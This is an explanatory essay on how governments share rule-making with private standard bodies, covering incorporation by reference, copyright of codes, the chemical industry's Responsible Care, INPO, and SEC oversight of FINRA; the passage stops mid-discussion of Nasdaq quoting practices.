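# Public regulators and private standard-setting bodies: dividing authority over high-stakes technologies

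## What do private standard-setting bodies do, and why do governments rely on them?

A private standard-setting body is a non-governmental organisation, run by an industry or as a non-profit, that writes technical or safety rules for others to follow. These rules specify how thick the wall of a steel pile must be, how an electrician must wire a house, or which tests a pressure vessel must pass. Many American cities take their building codes from private organisations, and private bodies also help regulate securities trading, electricity supply, organ transplants and the internet's naming system. According to press reports from September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body for the most capable AI models.

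In each of these fields, many of the people who understand the technology best work for the firms that sell it. A government has to hire or consult them if it writes every rule itself, and it needs a way to check their work if it leaves the rules to them. Most arrangements fall between these extremes, and they differ in which jobs the private body does and what legal force its decisions carry.

### Four jobs

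A private body can write rules, as ASTM International (once the American Society for Testing and Materials) does for steel, aluminium and many other products. It can test or inspect products, as the American safety company UL does with electrical appliances. It can enforce rules, as FINRA does when it fines or expels a stockbroker. And it can allocate something scarce, as a non-profit organisation in the United States does when it matches donor organs with patients.

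One organisation often does several of these jobs, but each needs different checks. Outsiders can read a written rule and criticise it. Lenient inspection is hard to detect until something breaks. A penalty falls on a particular firm or person, who will want a hearing, and someone always loses out in an allocation. A regulator that reviews only the text of rules will miss most of what happens in inspections, penalties and allocations.

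### Five legal links between a private body and the state

Suppose an association of hydrogen tank makers publishes a standard requiring the relief valve on every tank to open before the pressure reaches 110 per cent of the tank's rating. One maker sells a tank whose valve opens at 115 per cent.

If no law requires tanks to meet the standard, Harrow breaks no rule by selling one that fails it, and nobody can stop the sale for that reason. Customers may still go elsewhere, an insurer may raise the premium, and after an accident a court may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

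Now the legislature passes an act requiring tanks to conform to the 2026 edition of the association's standard. The act gives this private document legal force by citing it without reproducing its text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Harrow's tank becomes illegal, and government inspectors, rather than the association, will act against it. If the association tightens the limit to 105 per cent the following year, the legal limit stays at 110 per cent until the legislature or an agency adopts the new edition.

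Under a presumption of compliance, the act instead requires only that tanks withstand foreseeable use without bursting, and the authorities presume a tank is safe if it meets the standard. Harrow may keep its valve, but it has to prove by other evidence that its tank is safe, while competitors who followed the standard have much less to prove. In the European Union, this presumption applies to products that meet harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request.

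The legislature can go further and name the association in a statute as the standing drafter of tank rules. The statute gives a public agency, the overseeing regulator, approval power, so each rule takes effect only if the agency consents. The association proposes the 105 per cent limit to the agency, and once the agency approves it, the limit binds Harrow even if Harrow never joined the association.

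At the far end of the scale, the association becomes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, usually under a public regulator's supervision. Harrow has to belong to the association to sell tanks. The association's own inspectors find the 115 per cent valve, its panel fines or expels the company, and Harrow can appeal to the agency. FINRA has roughly this role for American stockbrokers.

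The order follows how much public work the private body does, which does not always match how tightly a standard binds a firm. Incorporation leaves Harrow no alternative to 110 per cent, while the presumption allows one. But incorporation adopts a finished document and may require nothing further of the association, while a legislature that relies on a presumption usually counts on the association to keep supplying standards.

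### The American preference for private standards

American law makes heavy use of incorporation by reference, so a binding requirement can be set out several documents away from the law that imposes it. Judge Restrepo (2026), in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, traced an example for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The city's building code adopts the 2018 International Building Code, a model code written by the private International Code Council. The model code requires steel pipe piles to meet the material requirements in ASTM's standard A252. Under A252, the wall of a pile may be at most 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness. That limit does not appear in the city's code itself, and the A252 table that converts the percentage into minimum thicknesses is in an appendix labelled "non-mandatory".

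In the United States, the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies "as a means to carry out policy objectives" that the agencies determine. Most other countries instead develop standards from the top down, through government agencies or quasi-public bodies, according to *Nonprofit Copying and Publication of Laws "Incorporated By Reference" is Fair Use* (Gesmer and Updegrove, 2023).

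The White House Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 sets out agencies' duty to prefer private standards. OMB (2016) allows an agency to decline a private standard that is inconsistent with law or "otherwise impractical", which includes a standard that would be ineffectual or more burdensome than another. An agency that uses a government standard instead must report its reasons. A determined agency can therefore decline a private standard as long as it justifies the decision.

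The Circular also leaves decisions about acceptable risk and the level of protection to the agency. It suggests that agencies can give less scrutiny to standards for measurement and testing than to those that rest on less objective factors. In practice, deciding how to measure safety, which is meant for private experts, overlaps with deciding how much safety to require, which is meant for public officials. For example, an engineer can defend 110 per cent as a sound figure for a relief valve, but choosing that figure also means deciding how many burst tanks to accept.

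To count as a voluntary consensus body, a private body must meet five OMB criteria: openness to interested parties; balance, with no single interest dominating; due process, including notice and time to comment on drafts; an appeals procedure; and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. A closed group of a few large firms would fail on openness and balance. But the Circular would still let agencies use the group's standards if they were suitable and no consensus standard existed. In a new field, where few bodies have written standards, agencies could easily come to rely on this exception routinely.

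### Who may read a standard that has become law?

ASTM draws about 70 per cent of its revenue from sales of its standards. A person bound by A252 therefore has to buy the text, find it elsewhere, or ask ASTM for a free copy through a procedure that seemed opaque to Restrepo's court. American judges have disagreed for decades about whether standards keep their copyright once they become law. According to a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, the federal appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits held in the 1990s that a private work keeps its copyright after a government adopts or refers to it, but the Fifth Circuit held in 2002 that a model code enters the public domain when it becomes law.

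The leading case began in 2013, when ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted thousands of standards online. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington avoided the constitutional question of a right to free access and turned to fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The trial court then found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards in dispute, and in 2023 the appeals court agreed. In 2020 the Supreme Court had ruled against the state of Georgia over the annotations to its official code. The Court wrote that "no one can own the law", but its rule depends on who the author is, and bars judges and legislators from holding copyright in their official work. Later courts that reached the issue have found that this rule does not cover private drafters. They have left the standards bodies with valid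 copyrights, but most have allowed the copying.

The 2026 ruling applied this reasoning to UpCodes, a for-profit company that lets anyone with an account read building codes for free and sells extra tools to subscribers. UpCodes had posted ten ASTM standards, and Restrepo's panel upheld a refusal to order their removal. The panel reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry the best current practice, while UpCodes publishes them to show what the law requires, including editions that ASTM has since replaced. The evidence of lost sales was weak because nobody had shown what share of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law.

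The ruling is provisional, and a fuller record could change the result. In an earlier suit over fire-safety codes, a federal court in California declined to rule for UpCodes on fair use without a trial, and the parties then settled. Copyright owners also reject the ruling's reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. Restrepo, however, wrote that his conclusion rested on what UpCodes does with the standards, not on its intent.

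The Pro Codes Act, a bill before Congress, would allow a standards body to keep its copyright in text incorporated into law if the public could read that text online for free. The National Fire Protection Association supports the bill. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the American Welding Society and SAE International oppose it in a press release, EIN Presswire's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026), arguing that it would weaken the copyrights that fund their work. Mondaq's *IBR And Fair Use*, a June 2026 commentary by lawyers who favour the bill, points out that it does not address fair use, so a defendant could concede the copyright and still win on fair use.

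The argument about access is also about funding. A standards body that cannot charge readers has to get the money elsewhere. If its members pay more, the largest contributors may well gain influence over what it writes. If the government pays, for instance through a fixed royalty for each standard it incorporates (an option the Congressional Research Service mentions), it gives up part of the saving that made private standards attractive.

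### Reasons for reliance, and the standing dangers

According to Restrepo, governments incorporate private standards to save public resources and to bring expertise into the law. Engineers who design tanks know which valves stick and which tests a manufacturer can game, and an agency might need years to hire people with the same experience.

Speed is a more limited advantage. A private body may well revise its rules faster than a legislature, but the public benefits only when the government adopts the revision. ASTM reviews its standards on a five-year schedule, and it had updated nine of the ten in the UpCodes case since the 2018 model code incorporated them, but Philadelphia's law still referred to the old editions. OMB asks agencies to review their references to standards every three to five years unless something urgent comes up. A law that adopted every future edition automatically would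 remove the delay, but it would also let a private committee change the law by itself.

Private bodies can also work across borders more easily than agencies can. A committee can seat engineers from twenty countries without a treaty, and manufacturers would rather meet a single standard than a different one in each country. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate.

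These advantages come with a risk of capture, in which a rule-maker or regulator comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because large firms can spare engineers for years of committee meetings while the neighbours of a hydrogen depot cannot. OMB recognises part of the problem when it tells agencies to consider whether fees and other barriers keep small firms, public interest groups and the general public from participating. But giving outsiders seats on a committee helps less than it appears to if they depend on the firms for their data.

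A standard can also shut out rivals. If the tank association required a particular type of brass valve, a newcomer with a better valve in another material could not sell it, and the safety rule would protect existing makers from competition. The Circular's preference for performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the association's members still choose the test.

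Secrecy makes both problems harder to detect. A standard that anyone can read may still have been written in a closed meeting, and firms may treat their accident data as trade secrets. Outsiders then see the final figure but not the argument behind it. When a rule fails, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. The association can say that the legislature chose to adopt its text, officials can say that they relied on the experts, and voters cannot dismiss the committee.

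### What high stakes add

The ordinary way to improve a standard is to wait for accidents and learn from them. This works less well for technologies that rarely fail but do enormous damage when they do. Suppose a strict rule holds the chance of a disaster somewhere in an industry to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a lax rule lets it rise to 1 in 100. Over ten years, the industry would avoid disaster 99 per cent of the time under the strict rule and 90 per cent under the lax one. A regulator therefore learns very little from a decade without disaster about which kind of rule it has. Liability law is also a weaker deterrent for these technologies, because a firm cannot pay damages beyond what it and its insurers can cover, and so has less reason than the public to prevent the very largest losses.

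A regulator reviewing an industry association's standard has to judge it by the tests and reasoning behind it, and in a fast-moving field the firms hold most of that material. They know about near misses, internal test results and the cost of a stricter limit. An agency that can reject a proposal but cannot see this information may be able to do little more than check that the association followed its own procedures.

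The firms have more at stake in each other's conduct than ordinary competitors do. After a serious accident at one plant, customers and legislators may not distinguish the careful operators from the careless one, and the whole industry can lose its licence to operate. Careful firms therefore have a motive to inspect their rivals and press them to improve. But all the firms also have a motive to keep a near miss quiet if they expect the news to damage every member.

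## Does industry self-regulation work without a public regulator?

The American chemical industry is a good place to test which of these motives is stronger. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of all chemical companies. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to restore its reputation on its own. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments that every member had to adopt. Environmental law still applied to every plant, but no public agency supervised the programme.

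King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each firm decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each firm graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

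### Did members of Responsible Care pollute less?

To find out, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of those firms belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business that year.

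Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But members cut theirs no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members sped up.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that the programme brought no visible benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully.

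A further difficulty is that firms chose whether to join Responsible Care. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods used the circumstances of a firm's other plants. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to come under the programme. But the New Jersey regulators have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so differences in membership that arise this way should reveal more about the programme than about the kind of firm that joins. The method fails if know-how from the New Jersey clean-up also makes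 it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the average decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and a somewhat different method, they found increases of only 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. They did not find that the programme reduced pollution on average in either the draft or the later paper.

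The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

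One programme could make plants both dirtier and safer because firms have different stakes in the two problems. An explosion wrecks the owner's equipment, stops production and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never learn of them. King and Lenox similarly distinguish clean air and water from the industry's shared reputation. Overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company only if people notice and blame the industry. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

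Some evidence suggests that the programme did protect its members. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that accidents at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after the industry's major crisis, and less harm once the industry had formed its new institution. If accidents became rarer, outsiders had some reason to be more forgiving, but members would have gained from that forgiveness even if their conduct had not changed.

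### Did outside inspection help?

An obvious remedy was to stop firms from assessing themselves. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change to third-party certification, and found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison of the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

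The design of the audits helps to explain these results. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, and a company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. By the time the audits began, the programme also required little that the law did not. According to an early draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), government rules covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. An audit of measured emissions, with a penalty for bad results, might have worked better, but the association did not try one.

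These studies do not fit easily with a hopeful account by Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested the programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he argues that effective programmes rely on a threat from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and forums where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had the forums from the start and added the checks in 2005, but it still had no outsider who would punish a member for failing.

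### Why an industry body prefers lax enforcement

An industry body may choose weak enforcement even when its members compete hard for customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled a self-regulatory organisation that polices fraud, as FINRA does among American stockbrokers. The organisation decides how often to investigate its members and how heavily to punish them. The members then compete for customers under those rules.

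Customers know that a broker may cheat them, so they want a contract under which he earns more by being honest than by cheating. If investigations are rare, his fees for honest work must be high. A broker who offered to work for less would attract nobody, because customers would expect him to steal the difference. Lax enforcement therefore keeps fees high despite competition.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A broker invests a client's money for a year, with an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Only the broker sees the result, so he can report no gain and keep the $1,000. The brokers' association investigates some of the reports of no gain. Each investigation costs $400, which clients end up paying. A broker who is caught returns the money and pays a $1,000 fine. To keep him honest, the client promises him a bonus, on top of his ordinary wage, whenever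 he reports a gain.

Let *p* be the chance that the association investigates a report of no gain. A broker who hides a gain ends up $1,000 ahead with probability 1 − *p* and $1,000 behind with probability *p*, so on average he makes:

1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 1,000 − 2,000*p*

If the association investigates 10 per cent of the reports, the bonus has to be at least $800. The broker earns it half the time, or $400 on average. The client keeps the other $200 half the time, or $100 on average, and pays an average of $20 towards investigations, which leaves $80. If the association investigated half the reports, the broker would gain nothing on average from fraud, so the client would not need to offer a bonus and would keep $400.

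Clients would choose to investigate half the reports. The association, which works for the brokers, would investigate as few as it could without driving clients away. If clients could earn $80 from a savings account instead, it would investigate 10 per cent.

Now suppose a government agency will take over if it can make clients better off. The agency is less efficient than the association, and each of its investigations costs $1,200. If it investigated half the reports, the average client would keep $200. The association can keep the agency out by leaving clients the same $200, which requires investigating 25 per cent of the reports.

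| Who sets enforcement | Reports investigated | Bonus for reporting a gain | Broker's average bonus | Client's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association alone | 10% | $800 | $400 | $80 |
| Association, under threat of a government takeover | 25% | $500 | $250 | $200 |
| Clients | 50% | $0 | $0 | $400 |

DeMarzo and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that the threat of government enforcement leads an industry body to do just enough to forestall it. The threat has this effect even if the government agency is less efficient than the industry body. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment whose results matched the model's predictions.

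Counting cases would not measure the agency's influence in the example, because it never opens one, and neither would an agency that posed no threat. If each of the agency's investigations cost $1,680, clients would keep only $80 under its rule, and the association could safely return to 10 per cent. A regulator therefore needs enough staff and information to make a takeover believable, even if it hopes never to carry one out.

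Customers can also protect themselves by avoiding firms with a bad reputation. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that investigations by an industry body can weaken the pressure this puts on firms and leave customers worse off, even though investigations identify cheating more precisely than reputation does. King and Lenox feared something similar in the chemical industry, where membership could be a "smoke screen" that made careless firms look careful.

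The model deals with fraud against customers, who can at least take their money elsewhere. A family living beside a chemical plant has no contract with its owner, and so no business to take elsewhere. An association that sets safety rules to protect such families has even less reason to be strict than the brokers' association in the example, unless a regulator, a court or the press gives it one.

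### Which firms keep their promises?

The model treats an industry body as a single decision-maker, but firms differ in whether they keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when those that had promised to regulate themselves went on to comply better with the law.

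Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor records, which a regulator would most like to reform, were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

The brokers' example, in which a threat improves enforcement, involves a different kind of threat from the one Short and Toffel studied, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. The brokers' association faces a constant possibility that the government will take over, whereas Short and Toffel looked at threats that firms faced when they made their promises. A manager who promises reform to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. The two results are compatible if the regulator steadily monitors the whole industry and does not bargain for promises with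 firms already in trouble. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Supporters of self-regulation usually point to nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors realised that another accident at any one plant could shut down all the others. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the companies' dependence on one another's safety.

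INPO sends a team of inspectors to each plant about every two years. Some of them are on loan from other companies' plants, so they know the work and are hard to fool. They watch operators and maintenance crews on the job and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5.

These ratings are not public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. There, the head of a badly run company has to face colleagues whose own businesses depend on how well he runs his reactors. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators jointly own, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

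The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of this pressure without a regulator's support. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had not fixed the problems. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a severe criticism of its management, and the company's chairman and president both left that year.

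INPO had the expertise to recognise a badly run plant, but it relied on the NRC's power to close one. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored its peers knew that the NRC might intervene.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study, and the claim would be hard to test the way economists tested Responsible Care. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. American plants became safer in the following years, but nobody can say with confidence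 how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Candour and public accountability

INPO's defenders say its inspections work because they are confidential. An operator who admits to a near miss helps other plants avoid the same mistake, but he may keep quiet if he expects newspapers to report the admission or lawyers to quote it in court. Executives may also accept harsh criticism more readily in private.

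The federal appeals court in Washington considered this argument in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). An anti-nuclear group had asked the NRC for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency on condition that it not release them without INPO's consent. The court allowed the NRC to withhold the reports, holding that the government may keep commercial information confidential if the supplier provided it voluntarily and would not normally make it public. The court reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering such information.

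The ruling protected the flow of information to the regulator, but people living near a reactor still could not find out what its most knowledgeable inspectors thought of it. They had to rely on the NRC to read INPO's findings and act on them. This arrangement is reasonable if the regulator has its own inspectors and publishes their findings, as the NRC does. If the regulator knew only what the industry chose to tell it, the same secrecy would prevent anyone outside the industry from judging whether the inspections were any good.

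Because a federal law required every plant, member or not, to report its emissions publicly, King and Lenox were able to discover that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were not cutting pollution faster than other firms. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. A regulator can require firms to report results publicly and still let them discuss near misses confidentially.

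### Can other industries copy INPO?

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list several advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and the NRC backed it. Government regulation limited competition between the companies, so an operator lost little by helping another run its plant better. The operators used similar technology, which made it easier for a visiting engineer to judge another company's plant, and they all stood to lose if any one of them had a serious accident.

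Few industries have all of these advantages. Chemical companies are numerous, make thousands of different products and guard their processes from rivals. Frontier AI developers are few, but they compete for the same customers.

Those who think other industries can copy INPO reply that governments created much of what made it work, and could do so again. A legislature can give a regulator the power to close dangerous plants, make firms report their accidents, and require them to carry insurance, which gives insurers a reason to care about inspections. King and Lenox suggest that independent certifiers, campaigners or the press might also act as "informed outsiders" who hold firms to their promises. The later studies of Responsible Care are evidence against relying on certifiers alone, but they do not rule out certifiers backed by a regulator. Limited competition is the hardest condition to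 reproduce, because restricting competition to make firms cooperate on safety would also raise prices and delay better products.

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled partly on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The commission recognised that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators do and have more secrets to protect. It wanted the institute to supplement stronger public regulation and to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

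## How does a regulator supervise a private body that writes and enforces binding rules?

In American stockbroking, unlike in the chemical and oil industries' self-regulation programmes, a public agency can overrule most of what the private body does. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation, writes rules for more than 3,300 brokerage firms, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

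Congress devised this arrangement in the 1930s because the SEC could not police thousands of small dealers. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covered the stock exchanges, but many dealers traded by telephone and belonged to no exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would discipline their own members under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part in self-regulation to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Only one general association of dealers registered, in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that policed brokers.

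Both the association and its supervisor, the SEC, gained power. Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, after experience exposed gaps in the private bodies' regulation, according to the Cato Institute. The SEC also used informal pressure to shape what those bodies did. Membership in the association was voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public.

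### Registration

Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registered securities associations*) lets an association of brokers apply to the SEC for registration. The SEC publishes the application and invites comments. Within 90 days it must either register the association or begin proceedings to decide whether to refuse.

The association must show that it can enforce the law against its own members. Its rules must protect investors, divide fees fairly and give accused members a fair hearing, and may not fix commissions. Members must have a fair say in choosing the directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities.

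An applicant has a strong incentive to meet these conditions, but it applies for registration only once. The SEC's everyday control over FINRA comes from section 19, which covers what happens afterward.

### How a FINRA rule takes effect

Under section 19(b), FINRA must file every proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve the change, reject it, or begin proceedings to consider rejecting it. The SEC can extend this period by 45 days. If it begins proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.

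If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved. This stops the agency from blocking a proposal by ignoring it, but a badly understaffed SEC could let a bad rule through without anyone deciding to approve it. The SEC also cannot slow the process by delaying publication. Once FINRA posts a filing on its website, the SEC has 15 days to send it to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If the SEC takes longer, its time to review the rule is counted from the date of the posting.

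The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it is consistent with the Act, even if SEC officials would have written it differently, and must reject it otherwise. This kind of approval power lets the private body write the first draft and make much of the choice among lawful policies.

A recent change to the rules on day trading followed this timetable. Since 2001, a customer who bought and sold a security within the same day at least four times in five business days had generally counted as a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. On 29 December 2025, FINRA filed a proposal to replace the fixed minimum with a requirement that customers hold enough of their own money to cover their risks at any point in the day.

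The SEC (2026) published FINRA's proposed rule on 14 January and took comments until 4 February. It initially had until 28 February to act, but on 28 January it extended the deadline by 45 days, to 14 April. FINRA (2026) filed a partial amendment in April, and the SEC approved the amended rule on the day of the deadline.

The SEC normally has to wait 30 days after publication before approving a rule, so that people can comment, but it can act sooner if it finds good cause. It used this exception for the amendment. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) both gave formal notice of the amendment and approved the rule. The new standards took effect on 4 June (FINRA, 2026), a little over five months after the filing.

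Goyder and Smith (2026) reported in *US SEC approves plan removing day-trading limit for small investors* that, according to the SEC's order, public comments "overwhelmingly supported" the plan. Brokers also welcomed it, and shares in Robinhood and Webull rose by 5.6 and 7.2 per cent before the market opened the next morning. More day trading means more business for the firms that fund FINRA. That does not make the change wrong, since many customers had resented the old limit. But a comment period mostly attracts people who already know what they stand to gain or lose, and those who will later lose their savings to day trading don't know it yet, so they have no reason to write to the SEC.

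A FINRA rule change takes effect on filing, without the SEC's prior approval, if it sets a fee, interprets an existing rule or concerns only FINRA's administration. For 60 days after filing, the SEC can suspend the change and begin proceedings, but anything FINRA did under the rule in the meantime remains valid. This procedure saves the SEC from reviewing trivial changes and also gives FINRA a reason to describe a new policy as an interpretation of an existing rule.

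### The power to rewrite a rule

Section 19(c) allows the SEC to add, change or delete FINRA's rules without FINRA's consent. The SEC must first publish the text of the amendment and its reasons, and let interested people argue against it in person as well as in writing. When it adopts the amendment, it must identify the facts it relied on and explain how it resolved any dispute about them. The amendment then becomes part of FINRA's rulebook, so FINRA has to enforce it.

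If FINRA refused to write a rule against some abuse, the SEC could write it. This makes the SEC much harder to defy than an agency that can only reject proposed rules. As in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat of intervention also gives FINRA a reason to act first.

Courts let the SEC rewrite a private body's rules only within the authority Congress has given it. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule under section 19(c) that barred exchanges and the dealers' association from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in 1990 because Congress had not given the SEC authority over how companies distribute votes among shareholders.

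### Appeals against penalties

Suppose FINRA fines a broker $50,000 and suspends him for a year for trading in a client's account without permission. Sections 19(d) to 19(f) of the Act require FINRA to notify the SEC and give the broker 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can also review the case on its own initiative. Under the Act, an appeal does not automatically delay a penalty, but FINRA's rules put this fine and suspension on hold until the SEC decides. If FINRA had barred the broker from the industry instead, the bar would stay in force during the appeal unless the SEC ordered otherwise.

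The SEC decides whether the broker did what FINRA says he did, whether this broke the rules, and whether the rules and FINRA's use of them are consistent with the Act. If it finds against the broker on every point, it can uphold the penalty, send the case back to FINRA, or reduce or cancel the penalty if it is excessive or needlessly restricts competition. Otherwise, it must set the penalty aside. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit has a similar right of appeal, and the SEC can order FINRA to admit it.

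These appeals protect brokers from harsh treatment, which matters because FINRA can end a person's career. They do little for a client who thinks FINRA was too lenient, because the SEC cannot increase a penalty on review and has nothing to review if FINRA never brings a case. To correct leniency, the SEC has to find it through its own inspections and then act against the broker directly. Section 19(h) lets it suspend or expel a member firm, or bar an individual, for wilful violations of securities law.

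### Penalties against the private body

FINRA must by law enforce the rules against its members unless it has a reasonable excuse not to. If it fails to do so, section 19(h) allows the SEC, after a hearing, to censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. The SEC can also remove a director or officer who wilfully broke the law, abused their authority or, without a reasonable excuse, failed to enforce the rules.

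Revoking FINRA's registration would leave thousands of firms without their main inspector, so the threat to do it is not very believable. The SEC has used milder penalties effectively. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices then moved in steps of 12.5 cents. By avoiding every other step, dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so an investor who bought and immediately sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 instead of $125.

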